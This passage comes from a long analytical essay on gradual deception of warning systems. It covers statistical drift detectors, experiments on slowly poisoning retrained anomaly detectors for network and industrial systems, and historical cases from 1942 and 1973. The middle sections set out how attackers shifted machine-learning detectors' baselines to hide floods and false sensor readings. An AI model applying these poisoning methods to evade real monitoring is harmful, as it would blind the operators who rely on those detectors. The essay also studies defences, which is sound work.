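The test raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. It subtracts an allowance *k* from each day's excess so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best allowance is half the shift one wants to catch, and the common default of 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

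With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, nothing accumulates until day 26, when the drift first exceeds the allowance. The total then grows by 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on, and passes 5 on day 47. By then activity has risen by 0.94 standard deviations, or about 14 vehicles.

The test requires the frozen reference. If the operators ran it against the 30-day moving average instead, the daily excess would be 0.31, below the allowance of 0.5, and the total would stay at zero indefinitely.

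Random variation changes the timing. R Documentation's *xDcusum.arl*, a manual page for statistical software, reproduces average delays that Gan published in 1992, with noise included. They are for an allowance of 0.25 and a limit of 8. The last column multiplies the rate of drift by the average delay:

| Drift per observation (standard deviations) | Average observations before the alarm | Approximate rise by then (standard deviations) |
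|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.02 | 35.2 | 0.70 |
| 0.005 | 76.3 | 0.38 |
| 0.001 | 187 | 0.19 |

Without noise, the test with these settings would raise the alarm on day 41 for a drift of 0.02, so noise brings the average alarm forward by about six days. In the table, raising activity more slowly doesn't seem to help the adversary much, because the alarm comes later but activity has risen less by then. Some of the alarms in the bottom row are due to chance, though, since the test would produce a false alarm roughly every 740 observations even with no drift.

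### What the defences cost when the change is innocent

Engineers judge such tests by their average run length, the expected number of observations before an alarm. This should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift, as SAS, a maker of statistical software, explains in its manual. By a standard approximation, the test with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5 produces a false alarm about once in 940 days at a base where nothing changes. The simple 3-deviation alarm produces one about once in 740 days. In theory, the cumulative-sum test therefore catches slow drift without raising more false alarms.

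That comparison assumes each day's activity is independent of the last, which is rarely true of armies. Training seasons last for weeks, so one busy day usually follows another. A cumulative-sum test would flag a normal summer of exercises as a shift unless its reference came from earlier summers.

Genuine growth is a harder problem. Suppose the base is expanding for ordinary reasons, at the same 0.02 standard deviations a day. The moving average follows the growth and raises no alarms. The frozen reference raises no alarms for five months, then raises one on most days until someone replaces it. The cumulative-sum test raises an alarm after about 47 days. If an analyst investigates, finds new barracks, and resets the reference to the current level, continued growth will trigger another alarm about 47 days later. That means about eight investigations a year for one base, or about two a day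 for a command that watches a hundred growing bases.

If a new regiment suddenly brings 60 vehicles, activity jumps by 4 standard deviations. A 30-day moving average that includes every day raises alarms for about eight days and then adapts. A detector that leaves out the days that raised an alarm, as in Kloft and Laskov's model, never adapts by itself because it excludes every observation that reflects the regiment's arrival. It raises an alarm every day, as does a detector with a frozen reference. The cumulative-sum test reaches its limit on the second day and every two days after that until someone updates the reference.

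The decision to reset is also a weak point. The cumulative-sum test can't distinguish an expanding base from a deliberate campaign, because both produce the same vehicle counts, so it only ensures that a person has to look. If analysts find a plausible explanation each time and reset the reference, four resets will raise the baseline by almost 4 standard deviations, which is as much as the preparations would add. Keeping the original reference would at least let them see the total change they had accepted.

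Barreno and colleagues suggest a more direct check, though they call their proposals speculative. Operators would keep a test set of known attacks and variants and run it through the detector each time it retrains. If the detector starts to miss many of them, something has gone wrong with its training. For the example base, the test set could contain simulated days with 180 vehicles. The original detector would flag all of them, and a detector whose average had risen to 145 would flag none. Because the check measures the loss of sensitivity, it works whether the cause is a deception or a new regiment, but it covers only preparations that someone has imagined in advance.

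## Experiments on network and industrial detectors

Unlike the averaging detector, most detectors in use are too complex to analyse on paper, so researchers attack them in experiments and count the misses. These experiments have mainly used detectors that monitor computer network traffic or sensors in industrial plants. Both kinds of detector are retrained regularly.

### A detector that learns how traffic varies

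Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, attacked a detector for backbone networks, which carry internet traffic between cities. The detector was meant to notice denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a target with traffic until it stops working. The data came from Abilene, an American research network with 12 hubs. Each of 54 links was measured every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week.

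The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the directions in which data vary most. On a backbone network, traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few directions account for most of the variation. The detector treated those directions as normal and raised an alarm when a measurement lay too far from them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the measurements on two links each have a standard deviation of 10 units and that their correlation is 0.9. Plotted against each other, they form a narrow diagonal cloud, and the detector learns the diagonal as the normal direction. If an attacker's flood adds 60 units to the first link alone, the resulting measurement lands about 42 units off the diagonal. The flood is obvious because ordinary measurements have a standard deviation of only about 3 units off the diagonal.

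Now suppose the attacker spends the week before the flood adding independent variation, with a standard deviation of 20, to traffic on the first link. The cloud stretches along that link's axis, and the learned direction tilts towards it. The same flood then lies only about 13 units from the learned direction, while ordinary measurements scatter around that direction by about 9. The detector now treats large swings on this link as normal, so the flood doesn't stand out.

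In the experiment, the attacker controlled one hub and could add traffic but not remove any. With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of floods. Adding an average of 4% more traffic to the affected links during training doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. Making the detector learn more directions did not help.

A fuller paper, *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), examined how much the attacker's knowledge mattered. An attacker who knew only the current traffic at its own entry point raised the miss rate from 3.67% to 28% by adding 10% more traffic. An attacker who knew the current and future traffic on every link, and could add traffic anywhere, raised it to 38% with the same amount and to about 90% with 30%. Rubinstein and colleagues considered that much knowledge unrealistic and included the case to find the limits of the attack. They also thought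 operators would probably notice 30% more traffic.

False alarms fell along with detections, so the remedy described earlier, in which operators stop retraining if the false alarm rate rises, would not have led them to stop. That remedy works when the baseline moves away from ordinary activity. Here the baseline widened to take in more activity, and operators might well have welcomed the drop in false alarms.

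At a 28% miss rate, the detector still caught nearly three-quarters of the floods, but Rubinstein and colleagues point out that the attacker could try again. A state preparing a nuclear strike could not count on a second attempt, so it would need a much higher chance of success before relying on this kind of deception.

### Adding traffic gradually

The detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, leaving out anything it had flagged. An attacker could therefore start with a little extra traffic and add more each week. Rubinstein and colleagues named this approach "Boiling Frog" after the folktale about a frog in slowly heated water. When traffic on the affected links grew by 5% a week, the miss rate reached 50% after three weeks. When it grew by 15% a week, the miss rate exceeded 70% in the same time.

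At growth rates of 1%, 2% and 5%, the detector's weekly filter rejected only about 5% of the added traffic each week. At 15%, it rejected much more at first, but the rejection rate fell to a similar level after about a month because the detector had learned from the traffic it had let through.

*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* describes gradual attacks as needing much less added traffic but taking moderately longer. The size of the reduction depends on how it is measured. Growth of 5% a week compounds to a peak of about 16% by the third week, only slightly below the 18% or so that a single-week attack needed to reach the same miss rate. The gradual attacker adds less in the earlier weeks and avoids a sudden jump, which probably matters more.

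The comparison is also loose because the single-week tests used recorded traffic, while the multi-week tests used simulated traffic with no long-term drift. Rubinstein and colleagues had planned to use six months of Abilene recordings, but the traffic changed so much that the detector didn't work consistently from week to week, even without an attacker. They argued that steady traffic was the easy case for the detector, so its failure there was strong evidence of a flaw. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show how well a slow attack would work amid real drift, which could hide the manipulation or undo it.

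### How much ANTIDOTE recovered

Rubinstein and colleagues built a defence called ANTIDOTE. Like ordinary PCA, it looks for the main directions of variation, but it measures variation in a way that a few extreme values can't distort. Ordinary PCA uses the standard deviation, which gives extreme values a lot of weight because it squares each value's distance from the average. ANTIDOTE instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the middle value among all the distances from the median.

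For example, the values 118, 119, 120, 121 and 122 have a standard deviation of about 1.6 and a median absolute deviation of 1. Adding two extreme values, 60 and 180, raises the standard deviation to about 35 but the median absolute deviation only to 2. ANTIDOTE also uses medians to set its alarm threshold, so an attacker can't easily inflate the threshold either.

The defence recovered most of the lost performance. With 10% extra traffic, the original detector's trade-off between detections and false alarms became much worse, whereas ANTIDOTE's was "only slightly affected", according to Nelson, who worked on both papers. ANTIDOTE protected nearly all the routes through the network and rejected more of the contaminated training data. On clean data, it performed about as well as the original detector.

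This protection fails once an attacker supplies more than half of the observations, because the attacker can then move the median wherever it likes. The attacker on Abilene did not come close to that share, but a state that runs its own missile bases far exceeds it.

### Neural detectors at a water plant

Later experiments covered neural networks and physical machinery. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied detectors for industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, valves and heaters. Their detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of sensor readings and tries to reconstruct them. After training on normal data, it reconstructs normal readings well and unfamiliar ones badly, and a large enough error triggers an alarm.

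The attacker in the experiments had taken over a sensor and wanted to send a false reading, such as a low water level when the tank was full, so that the pumps would overfill it. To prepare, the attacker sent false readings that were closer to the true values and raised no alarm, and the detector retrained on them. The attacker knew everything about the detector, including when it retrained.

Kravchik and Shabtai used recordings from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore, where 51 sensors and other devices were logged every second for 11 days. They chose ten recorded attacks and could not hide any of them at full size. They could get four past the detector by shrinking them to between about a third and 70% of their original size. One of those four needed no preparation, because shrinking alone put it below the alarm threshold.

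Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of the four successful attacks, and halving the threshold stopped the fourth. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that detectors of this kind "cannot easily be manipulated".

They offered two explanations. The first was that physical quantities constrain one another. A tank that is supposedly emptying should not have water pouring into it, so a detector that has learned this relationship will flag a false level reading. The second was that their network was small, which left little room to change what it accepted without making its predictions for normal data worse. A simpler reason was that in most of the recorded attacks, the false reading lay far outside the range of the training data. One sensor showed 1.8 on a scale where the highest normal value was 1.

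### Why the later papers found more weakness

A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, reported nearly the opposite. They used data from the same plant and another small autoencoder, but most of the attacks now succeeded. They calculated the preparatory readings in two ways, by moving in large steps from normal values towards the attack, or by using the network's own training mathematics to find the most effective change. They also varied how many consecutive readings the detector examined together. The table gives the number of attacks they managed to hide, out of seven:

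| Readings examined together | Large steps | Training mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 20 | 6 | 5 |
| 30 | 6 | 4 |

Kravchik and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but differences between the experiments probably account for much of it. The 2021 paper left out three of the original ten attacks, all of which had failed in 2020 and two of which involved by far the most extreme reading. It also simulated the remaining attacks instead of using the recordings, because the true sensor values during the recorded attacks were unknown. In the simulations, no false reading differed from the true one by more than the width of the sensor's normal range.

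Two of the attacks succeeded against the 2021 detector even when it tracked the same four signals that had prevented poisoning in 2020, so the number of sensors does not explain the difference. Adding related sensors was therefore a weaker defence than it had first appeared.

The thresholds used probably made the 2021 detector look worse than necessary. Kravchik and colleagues tested four of the seven attacks at a threshold of 0.2, though they found that 0.05 would have caused no false alarms on this dataset. They tested the other three at 0.1, and one of those was the only attack the large-step method ever failed to hide.

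Together, the papers suggest that a detector's resistance depends heavily on how far the planned attack is from normal. This agrees with the mathematics of the averaging detector, where an attacker can shift the average slightly with little effort.

### Defences and their costs

Lowering the threshold was the clearest improvement. It forced the attacker to use more preparatory samples, and below a certain level the attack failed. The plant's data were unusually regular, so a military base could not lower the threshold as far without causing false alarms.

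Poisoning was also harder when the detector examined longer sequences of readings, because false readings then had to fit a longer history. Longer sequences made detection only slightly worse. On a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the detector's score fell from 0.846 with single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831 with longer sequences.

Kravchik and colleagues then ran two detectors side by side, one examining 2 readings at a time and the other 22, and let either raise the alarm. They tested this only on artificial signals. The attacker needed considerably more samples to fool the pair than to fool either detector alone, but still succeeded in every test. The larger of two attacks took 8 samples against the short-sequence detector, 5 against the long-sequence detector, and 62 against both. The smaller attack took 5, 3 and 12.

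The network's design also limited the attack. Its final layer could not produce values beyond a fixed range, so retraining could not make it reproduce an extreme reading. With unlimited time, an attacker could make the detector accept almost anything inside that range, but nothing well outside it. A military warning system could similarly sound an alarm whenever more than a certain number of launchers were in the field, whatever the recent average. As with a frozen reference, someone would have to revise the limit when forces really grew.

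### A plant that reacts

*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to two more water-system datasets and a simulated chemical plant. Unlike recorded data, the simulation could respond to an attacker, as a real plant does. In it, the attacker falsified one sensor to force a safety shutdown elsewhere in the plant, while automatic controllers kept trying to correct the disturbance.

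All four attacks in the simulation succeeded after 4 to 11 preparatory samples. Without these samples, the detector raised 73 to 349 alerts per attack. With them, it raised none in three attacks and 71 in the fourth, where the alerts came just before the shutdown, too late to be useful.

The attacks required many trial runs, however. The false data fed in to prepare each attack disturbed the plant, which changed how it responded to the next false data and sometimes risked shutting it down too early. Kravchik and colleagues therefore trained one model to predict the plant's response and another to predict shutdowns. The shutdown models used 518 to 19,537 trial runs per attack. The method based on the mathematics of training was too erratic to use in the simulation.

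They also tested attacks designed for the wrong detector. In 70 test configurations, they prepared false readings against an autoencoder and fed them to a neural network with a different architecture. The readings reduced the second network's error about as much as they had reduced the autoencoder's, but never enough to hide the attack. An attacker who allowed a larger margin might have succeeded.

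Smaller mistakes about the detector hindered the attacker less. False readings designed for a detector that examined short sequences usually worked against one that examined longer sequences, although the reverse usually failed. These tests made the attacker's task easier because the detector took in all the false readings at once, without first screening them for anomalies.

These results support keeping a warning system's design secret and running several different designs. A determined state might still learn the design through espionage.

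### Newer experiments

PCA and small autoencoders are old technology by 2026 standards, and there is little evidence on newer detectors. The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* still listed gradual poisoning over many rounds of learning as a topic for future research. According to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), there is much less direct research on corrupted training data for industrial detectors than on disguising attacks at run time. For detectors that keep retraining, it cites work by Kravchik and his colleagues.

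*Online AutoML* (2026) tested whether drift detectors, which alert operators when incoming data have changed, also reveal poisoning. Its classifiers learned continuously from the traffic of internet-connected devices. When the attacker swapped the labels on training data, none of the drift alarms coincided with an altered sample. When the attacker added noise instead, few did. In one configuration, 1 of 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned sample.

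That is discouraging, but requiring exact coincidence makes the test strict, because a drift detector may respond only after several errors. These systems also learned from labelled examples of attacks, which a nuclear warning system does not have.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied drift detectors that work alongside malware classifiers. Attacks designed for the classifiers worked differently against the drift detectors, so data that fools one may not fool the other. As with the paired autoencoders, an attacker may have to fool both models at once.

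These experiments don't show that newer models resist slow manipulation better. If small networks are hard to poison, as Kravchik and Shabtai suggest, larger ones may be more vulnerable, because they have more freedom to accept one false pattern while still handling normal data well. But the 2021 detector was also small, and it was easy to fool. Better models may recognize more complicated relationships between sensors, which would help against a single false reading but less against an exercise in which every sensor reports something real.

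### How military warning differs

The researchers had far more data than a military warning system would have. Rubinstein and colleagues simulated a flood on each of 144 routes at each of 2,016 times, so each miss rate they calculated was based on about 290,000 test attacks. The water-plant recordings contained almost a million entries. An analyst who counts vehicles at a base once a day gets 365 observations a year and possibly no attacks. A percentage such as 24% or 50% therefore describes a particular network and cannot be used as an estimate for nuclear warning.

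The attackers also knew more than a foreign government normally would. Kravchik's attacker could calculate a false reading, test it on a copy of the detector, and adjust it before sending it. A state planning exercises gets no such feedback. If no alarm becomes public, the state can't tell whether the other side's baseline has moved, the satellites missed the exercise, or analysts noticed it and kept quiet.

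Network attackers inject traffic, and attackers of industrial plants falsify a sensor's readings, both of which can take little effort once they have access. A state has to move real forces, so a long campaign is less attractive than the experiments would suggest.

In another respect, though, a state has an advantage over an attacker who falsifies sensor readings, because a real military exercise produces vehicle movements, radio signals and fuel deliveries that are consistent with one another, while a false water level can contradict the flow meter next to it.

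## Radar jamming before the Channel Dash of 1942

Writers on deception often cite the Channel Dash as an example of gradual conditioning in war, in this case through radio noise. In early 1942, the German battlecruisers *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* and the heavy cruiser *Prinz Eugen* lay at Brest in western France. Hitler wanted them back in German waters, and on 12 February they steamed up the English Channel and past Dover in daylight. They had been at sea for about 12 hours before the British discovered them. As they approached the Strait of Dover, German transmitters jammed British coastal radars by sending out noise on the radars' frequencies to mask the ships' echoes.

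Sudden heavy jamming should have alerted the British. In the usual account, the Germans avoided alerting them by jamming the radars briefly each day in January and lengthening the jamming a little each time, until operators took it for atmospheric interference. If this account is true, the Germans carried out a "Boiling Frog" attack on human operators, gradually changing what they treated as normal.

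### How the story spread

The journalist John Deane Potter told this version in his book *Fiasco* (1970), and a 1980 CIA research paper repeated it. The US Army's *FM 90-2*, a deception manual that draws on the CIA paper, presents the case as a "now-classic" use of conditioning.

Other accounts give different timings. In *'Executive Fuller!'*, Byford, a serving RAF officer, writes that the jamming built up over two weeks. The RAF's *Squadron Leader Bill Igoe and the 1942 Channel Dash* (2022) and the Canadian War Museum's *Electronic Warfare* give shorter periods.

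| Account | Period of earlier jamming | How the jamming changed |
|---|---|---|
| Potter | January | Lasted longer each day |
| US Army | Not given | Came at the same time every day, with no increase |
| Byford | Two weeks | Grew longer and stronger |
| RAF | From early February | Began at low power and slowly grew stronger |
| Canadian War Museum | Three days | Grew stronger |

These accounts cannot all be right. The US Army uses the case to illustrate how people miss small changes that add up, yet in its version nothing changes from day to day. For the build-up, Byford cites only a page in a 1975 book by Peter Kemp. The disagreement suggests that these writers were not working from a record of the jamming itself, though the story could still be true and have picked up errors in retelling.

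### What the Germans planned

Ghost Bombers' *Unternehmen Cerberus*, part of a website on the wartime Luftwaffe, quotes German planning documents. On 3 January, the navy asked for the heaviest possible jamming during the passage and noted that its signals chief had promised about ten transmitters on the Channel coast by mid-February. Those transmitters are therefore unlikely to have produced daily jamming throughout January, though the Luftwaffe had its own jammers.

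By 1 February, Luftflotte 3, the German air fleet in France, had prepared to start jamming the eastern Channel half an hour before dawn on the day of the operation. The navy's western command objected on 5 February. It expected the ships to get through the night unseen and thought that jamming at daybreak would only alert the British, because it was certain that they recognised any jamming at once. It wanted the jamming to begin abruptly when the ships were off Fécamp, a port northeast of Le Havre, unless the British had already spotted them. The next day, the two services agreed to follow the navy's plan in the Strait of Dover, while the Luftwaffe kept control of the jamming around Cherbourg.

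This is hard to reconcile with the usual account. If the Germans had just spent a month teaching British operators to ignore jamming, the navy had little reason to fear that jamming would give the ships away. Several versions credit the scheme to General Wolfgang Martini, head of the Luftwaffe's signals service. He could have run it without telling the navy, but then the operation's planners would have timed their jamming without knowing about a deception meant to help them.

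The navy's letter suggests that the Germans had jammed British radars before, since otherwise they could hardly have known how the British reacted. But the Germans had drawn the opposite conclusion from the one in the usual account.

In an April review of the operation, quoted in Ghost Bombers, the same command referred to the "first deployment" of jamming transmitters against the British radars that located ships. If the command was right, those radars had not been jammed before, but radars that watched for aircraft might have been.

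### What the British noticed

The best evidence that repeated jamming dulled the British response comes from Roskill's *Coastal Warfare*, a chapter of the official British naval history. Roskill writes that the jamming on 12 February began at about 9:20, but because there had been intermittent jamming for some weeks, nobody attached much significance to it until it became continuous an hour later. He doesn't mention a gradual increase, a German plan to accustom the operators, or any confusion with atmospheric interference.

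The official inquiry also criticised the slow reaction. The government initially kept the inquiry's report secret because, Clement Attlee told Parliament in March 1942, the technical detail would have helped the enemy (Hansard, 1942). McMurtrie (1946) summarised the report in *Why 'Scharnhorst' and 'Gneisenau' Escaped* when it was published. He wrote that the British took about two hours to grasp the significance of the jamming, and that if they had grasped it earlier, they might have investigated other radar signals and found the ships sooner.

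R. V. Jones, who headed scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, is the most important witness for the usual account. In his memoir *Most Secret War* (1978), he wrote that Martini's officers had subtly and gradually increased the jamming so that the British would get used to it. Jones was close to the events, but he published this 36 years later. According to Ghost Bombers, the holder of his post wrote in July 1942 that German jamming had never been "both sustained and powerful" before the Channel Dash. That judgement is consistent with weak or brief jamming beforehand, but not with a build-up to anything like the level of 12 February.

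Officials at an Air Ministry meeting on 23 February treated the jamming as intentional and put it between 09.30 and 19.30. They thought it was still not a very good attempt, but "of a better type than experienced previously", which again points to earlier jamming. They did not realise that some of it had come from aircraft. Fritz Trenkle, a historian and veteran of the Luftwaffe's signals branch, later wrote that two bombers had carried transmitters designed to create false echoes.

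The minutes don't establish what the operators believed that morning. Eleven days later, everyone knew that German warships had passed, so it was easy to see the interference as deliberate. Logs from January would be better evidence, but they may be patchy. By 2 March, after the ships had escaped, Coastal Command, the RAF's maritime force, had issued instructions to record and report all suspected jamming of its own equipment.

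On this evidence, the British had probably experienced intermittent jamming for some weeks and reacted slowly partly because they were used to it. The claim that the Germans increased the jamming step by step to accustom them to it is much weaker, because it rests on later accounts that contradict one another and conflicts with a German letter written a week before the operation. Operators could also have recognised the jamming as German, rather than mistaking it for atmospheric interference, and still thought it routine.

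### Why the ships got so far

Jamming can explain only the last two hours or so of the 12 hours in which the British failed to detect the German ships. The Admiralty had predicted on 2 February that the ships would probably come up the Channel, but Admiral Ramsay, the commander at Dover, expected them to reach the Strait at or before daylight. Coastal Command flew three night patrols with radar-equipped aircraft, and all three missed the ships.

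The first patrol watched the entrance to Brest. Its aircraft turned back with a faulty radar, leaving a gap of about three hours, according to McMurtrie. A later aircraft came within radar range of the ships for only a few minutes and detected nothing. On the second patrol, off northern Brittany, the radar also failed, and Coastal Command neither sent a replacement nor told Ramsay. The third patrol covered the stretch from Le Havre to Boulogne. Byford writes that a station commander recalled it early for fear of fog, just before the ships would have come within range, but Roskill says it functioned normally and the ships never came within range.

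Roskill considers the failure of the patrols the main reason the British did so little damage. The inquiry criticised Coastal Command for not sending an aircraft down the Channel at dawn to make up for the failed patrols. Commanders who had not heard about the failures assumed that the ships were still in harbour and let their forces return to normal readiness.

In the morning, low cloud and poor visibility hid the ships from routine fighter patrols. British radars picked up German aircraft north of Le Havre from 8:25, but this aroused little suspicion because such activity was common. German rehearsals may partly explain why. Byford reports that the Luftwaffe flew 450 practice sorties for the operation between 22 January and 10 February. If British radars detected many of them, the sorties would have made German fighters over the Channel look more ordinary, even though the Germans flew them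 for practice.

The jamming also left radars that worked on wavelengths of 10 and 50 centimetres unaffected, and a new Type 271 set at Swingate, on the cliffs above Dover, tracked something moving northeast at 25 knots. The British first identified it as air-sea rescue aircraft. The RAF recounts that Squadron Leader Bill Igoe, a controller at Biggin Hill, came on duty later and realised that the objects were far too slow for aircraft and too fast for a merchant convoy, but about right for battleships. He warned his group headquarters and sent two Spitfires to look, but the headquarters did not give his warning the priority it deserved.

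The Germans could hardly have removed that clue, because the ships had to move fast to get through before the British could organise an attack. The radar had supplied the necessary information, but people had fitted it to a familiar explanation.

The British lost more time after pilots had seen the ships. Two other Spitfires flew over them at 10:42, but the pilots reported this only after landing at 11:09. Roskill says they were flying too low for a radio message to get through, while Byford attributes their silence to strict orders. The British did not set their prepared attack in motion until nearly 11:30.

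Secrecy made this worse. Byford writes that only a few senior officers in each RAF command knew what the plan's codeword, Fuller, meant. Grabo argued that strategic warning should make tactical warning easier to believe, but many of the people who needed the government's accurate forecast did not have it. The inquiry found that the fighter group responsible for the area was "not sufficiently alive" to the possibility that the ships were coming out.

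The inquiry doubted that the available forces could have crippled the ships even if the British had known of their departure at once.

### Crediting the enemy with the failure

The Germans planned to jam the radars, and the British had met jamming before and reacted slowly. A deliberate scheme to get the British used to jamming would explain all of these facts, which is why the usual account caught on. But the facts would also follow if the Germans had jammed now and then for other reasons, such as testing their transmitters, and the British had got used to it.

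People on both sides were inclined to attribute the morning's confusion to German skill, and the Germans had their own reasons to credit the jamming. In March, the naval signals service received a telegram with praise for the radar service's "vital contribution" and a request for proposals for decorations. The naval command claimed in its review that the jamming had kept the ships hidden until Cap Gris Nez, opposite Dover, which they passed shortly before noon by British time. By then the Swingate radar had tracked them, and British pilots had flown over them more than an hour earlier.

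A slow reaction shows at most that the watcher had become used to something. To show that the adversary intended this, historians would need evidence from before the event, such as an order to increase the jamming in steps. A British log showing a steady rise in jamming would help, but new transmitters coming into service could also explain the rise.

### Electronic emissions as a means of conditioning

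The method is plausible, even though the Channel Dash is a doubtful example of it. Running a transmitter costs far less than sending dozens of extra vehicles to a base for ten weeks, and its operators can adjust the power and timing in very small steps.

Unlike repeated exercises, which make certain movements seem normal, repeated jamming makes it seem normal for a sensor to work badly. Software that skips jammed readings as missing data would raise no alarm, even though a sensor failure at a critical moment may itself be a warning.

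Operators can guard against this by treating interference as data and tracking it against its own baseline. If jamming lasts 5 minutes on the first day and a minute longer each day after that, a comparison with the previous day shows only one extra minute. A comparison with the first day shows that after 30 days the jamming lasts seven times as long. A frozen reference therefore helps here too, but only if someone logs the interference from the start.

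Repeated jamming is also risky for the adversary, because it gives the other side time to locate the transmitters and bring in sensors on other frequencies. Such variety can be useful, as it was in 1942, when some radar sets worked through the jamming.

In principle, repeated jamming could also weaken missile-attack warning, which exercises barely affect. It could accustom operators to a radar that often fails, even though it would not change a missile's signature. Infrared satellites would still detect the launch unless the adversary interfered with them too. Regular interference with either would also be dangerous for the adversary, because a government that feared a first strike might take the loss of its sensors as the start of one.

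## Egypt's exercises in 1973 and a study of false alerts before battles

In October 1973, Egypt massed an army along the Suez Canal during a publicly announced exercise and then attacked across the canal. Egypt certainly used the exercise as cover, whereas it is uncertain whether the Germans deliberately accustomed the British to jamming before the Channel Dash. Israel had watched Egyptian exercises for years and assumed this was another. It is harder to say how much of Israel's surprise came from its familiarity with the exercises, because its intelligence service also made other mistakes.

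### From the ceasefire of 1970 to the attack

In 1967, Israel took the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria. It held both with a small standing army. Reservists made up 80% of its forces, according to Brookings' *Enigma*, a former intelligence officer's history of the 1973 intelligence failure. Israeli plans required at least two days' warning to get the reservists to the front. In 1972, the Directorate of Military Intelligence promised in writing that five or six days' warning was much more likely.

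After fighting along the Suez Canal stopped in August 1970, the Egyptian army held exercises almost every year. Zaki Shalom, an Israeli historian, writes in The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming* that each exercise made Israelis fear an invasion of Sinai, but nothing happened.

A more specific warning came in April 1973 from Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's late president Nasser and a paid informant of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. He sent the code word for imminent war and said that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Israeli military intelligence considered this very unlikely, but the army called up some reservists and moved a few units forward. No attack came in May.

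Accounts disagree on how much this alert cost, and no figure is established well enough to rely on. The limited call-up that Brookings describes would have cost far less than a full mobilisation.

When an Egyptian exercise ended in May, the anti-aircraft missiles, the equipment for bridging the canal and many artillery units stayed near the front. Egypt therefore had less to move in October, and anyone who compared October with the summer would have seen a smaller increase. Comparing October with a fixed baseline from before May would have shown the whole increase.

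Israel received more warnings in September. King Hussein of Jordan, who was officially at war with Israel but met its leaders in secret, told Prime Minister Golda Meir on the 25th that the Syrian army was in position to attack. He thought Egypt would join in. Defence Minister Moshe Dayan sent some reinforcements to the Golan, but the heads of military intelligence dismissed the warning as too vague.

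On 1 October, Egypt began an exercise called Tahrir 41, which its newspapers said would last until the 7th. The army called up reservists, cancelled leave and moved ammunition to the canal. Nearly all of its soldiers thought they were only on an exercise. Israel later surveyed 4,000 prisoners and found that 95% had learned of the war only on the morning it began. Of 18 captured colonels, four had known on 4 October. Soldiers who think they are on an exercise talk and behave accordingly, so eavesdropping on ordinary units would have revealed little.

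The build-up was still easy to see. The Forward's *in the trenches panic and disillusionment* describes a week of large convoys reaching the Egyptian lines. By 5 October the Egyptians were raising their sand ramparts every day and preparing slopes at dozens of points for launching rubber boats. General Albert Mendler, who commanded the only Israeli armoured division in Sinai, suspected that war was coming, but military intelligence still called the activity an exercise. That same day, Soviet transport aircraft began flying the families of Soviet diplomats and advisers out of Egypt and Syria.

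Marwan sent the code word again and met the head of the Mossad in London that evening. His warning reached Israel at about 4 a.m. on 6 October, ten hours before the attack, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*. Mobilisation began about five hours later, and the first reservists were just arriving at their bases when the war broke out. According to Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, Meir had accepted the chief of staff's case for a large call-up but decided against a pre-emptive air strike, partly because she expected to need American help. Marwan had predicted an attack at 6 p.m., the hour in the war plan he knew, but Egypt and Syria had since moved it to 2 p.m.

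### Conditioning, a fixed belief and unused equipment

Without its earlier exercises at the canal, Egypt could hardly have passed off this build-up as routine. The false alarm in May helped too, both by making people tired of alarms and by giving more authority to those who had dismissed it. On 3 October Aryeh Shalev, the head of research in military intelligence, told Meir that the Egyptians were exercising and reminded her that his directorate had been right in May.

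Egyptian writers tend to credit planning. Ahram Online's *Strategic deception in the October War* attributes the surprise to a deception plan Egypt's leaders adopted to protect their preparations. The evidence of planning is strong for Tahrir 41 but weaker for the earlier exercises, because an army that intends to cross a defended canal has to practise, and Egypt may have realised only later that its training made good cover. The May alert is also ambiguous. If Sadat, Egypt's president, really meant to attack in May and then postponed, Marwan's warning was correct when he gave it, like the 1940 warnings that looked false because of Hitler's postponements.

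A few harmless exercises shouldn't have made anyone very confident that the next one would be harmless too. If Israel had watched four, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from a short record, would put the chance that the next was an attack at (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 17%. The rule assumes no other knowledge, so it probably overstates the danger, but it shows that four exercises alone give little reassurance. Israeli military intelligence had put the probability of a canal crossing "close to zero" at the end of 1972, before the May alert, so most of its confidence must have come from something other than the exercises.

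Its main source was a belief, which Israelis called "the concept", that Egypt would not attack without Arab partners and a way to counter the Israeli air force. Countering it meant having long-range aircraft to bomb Israeli airfields and Scud missiles to threaten Tel Aviv. Marwan had reported this as Egyptian thinking. Israeli analysts went further and concluded that the Arab states would not go to war for years, because they would lose.

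After April, Marwan, the informant behind the concept, reported that it was out of date because Sadat now considered anti-aircraft missiles sufficient cover for a crossing and an advance of five miles. The analysts kept their estimate, even after the Soviet Union supplied Scuds, one of the missing weapons, in August.

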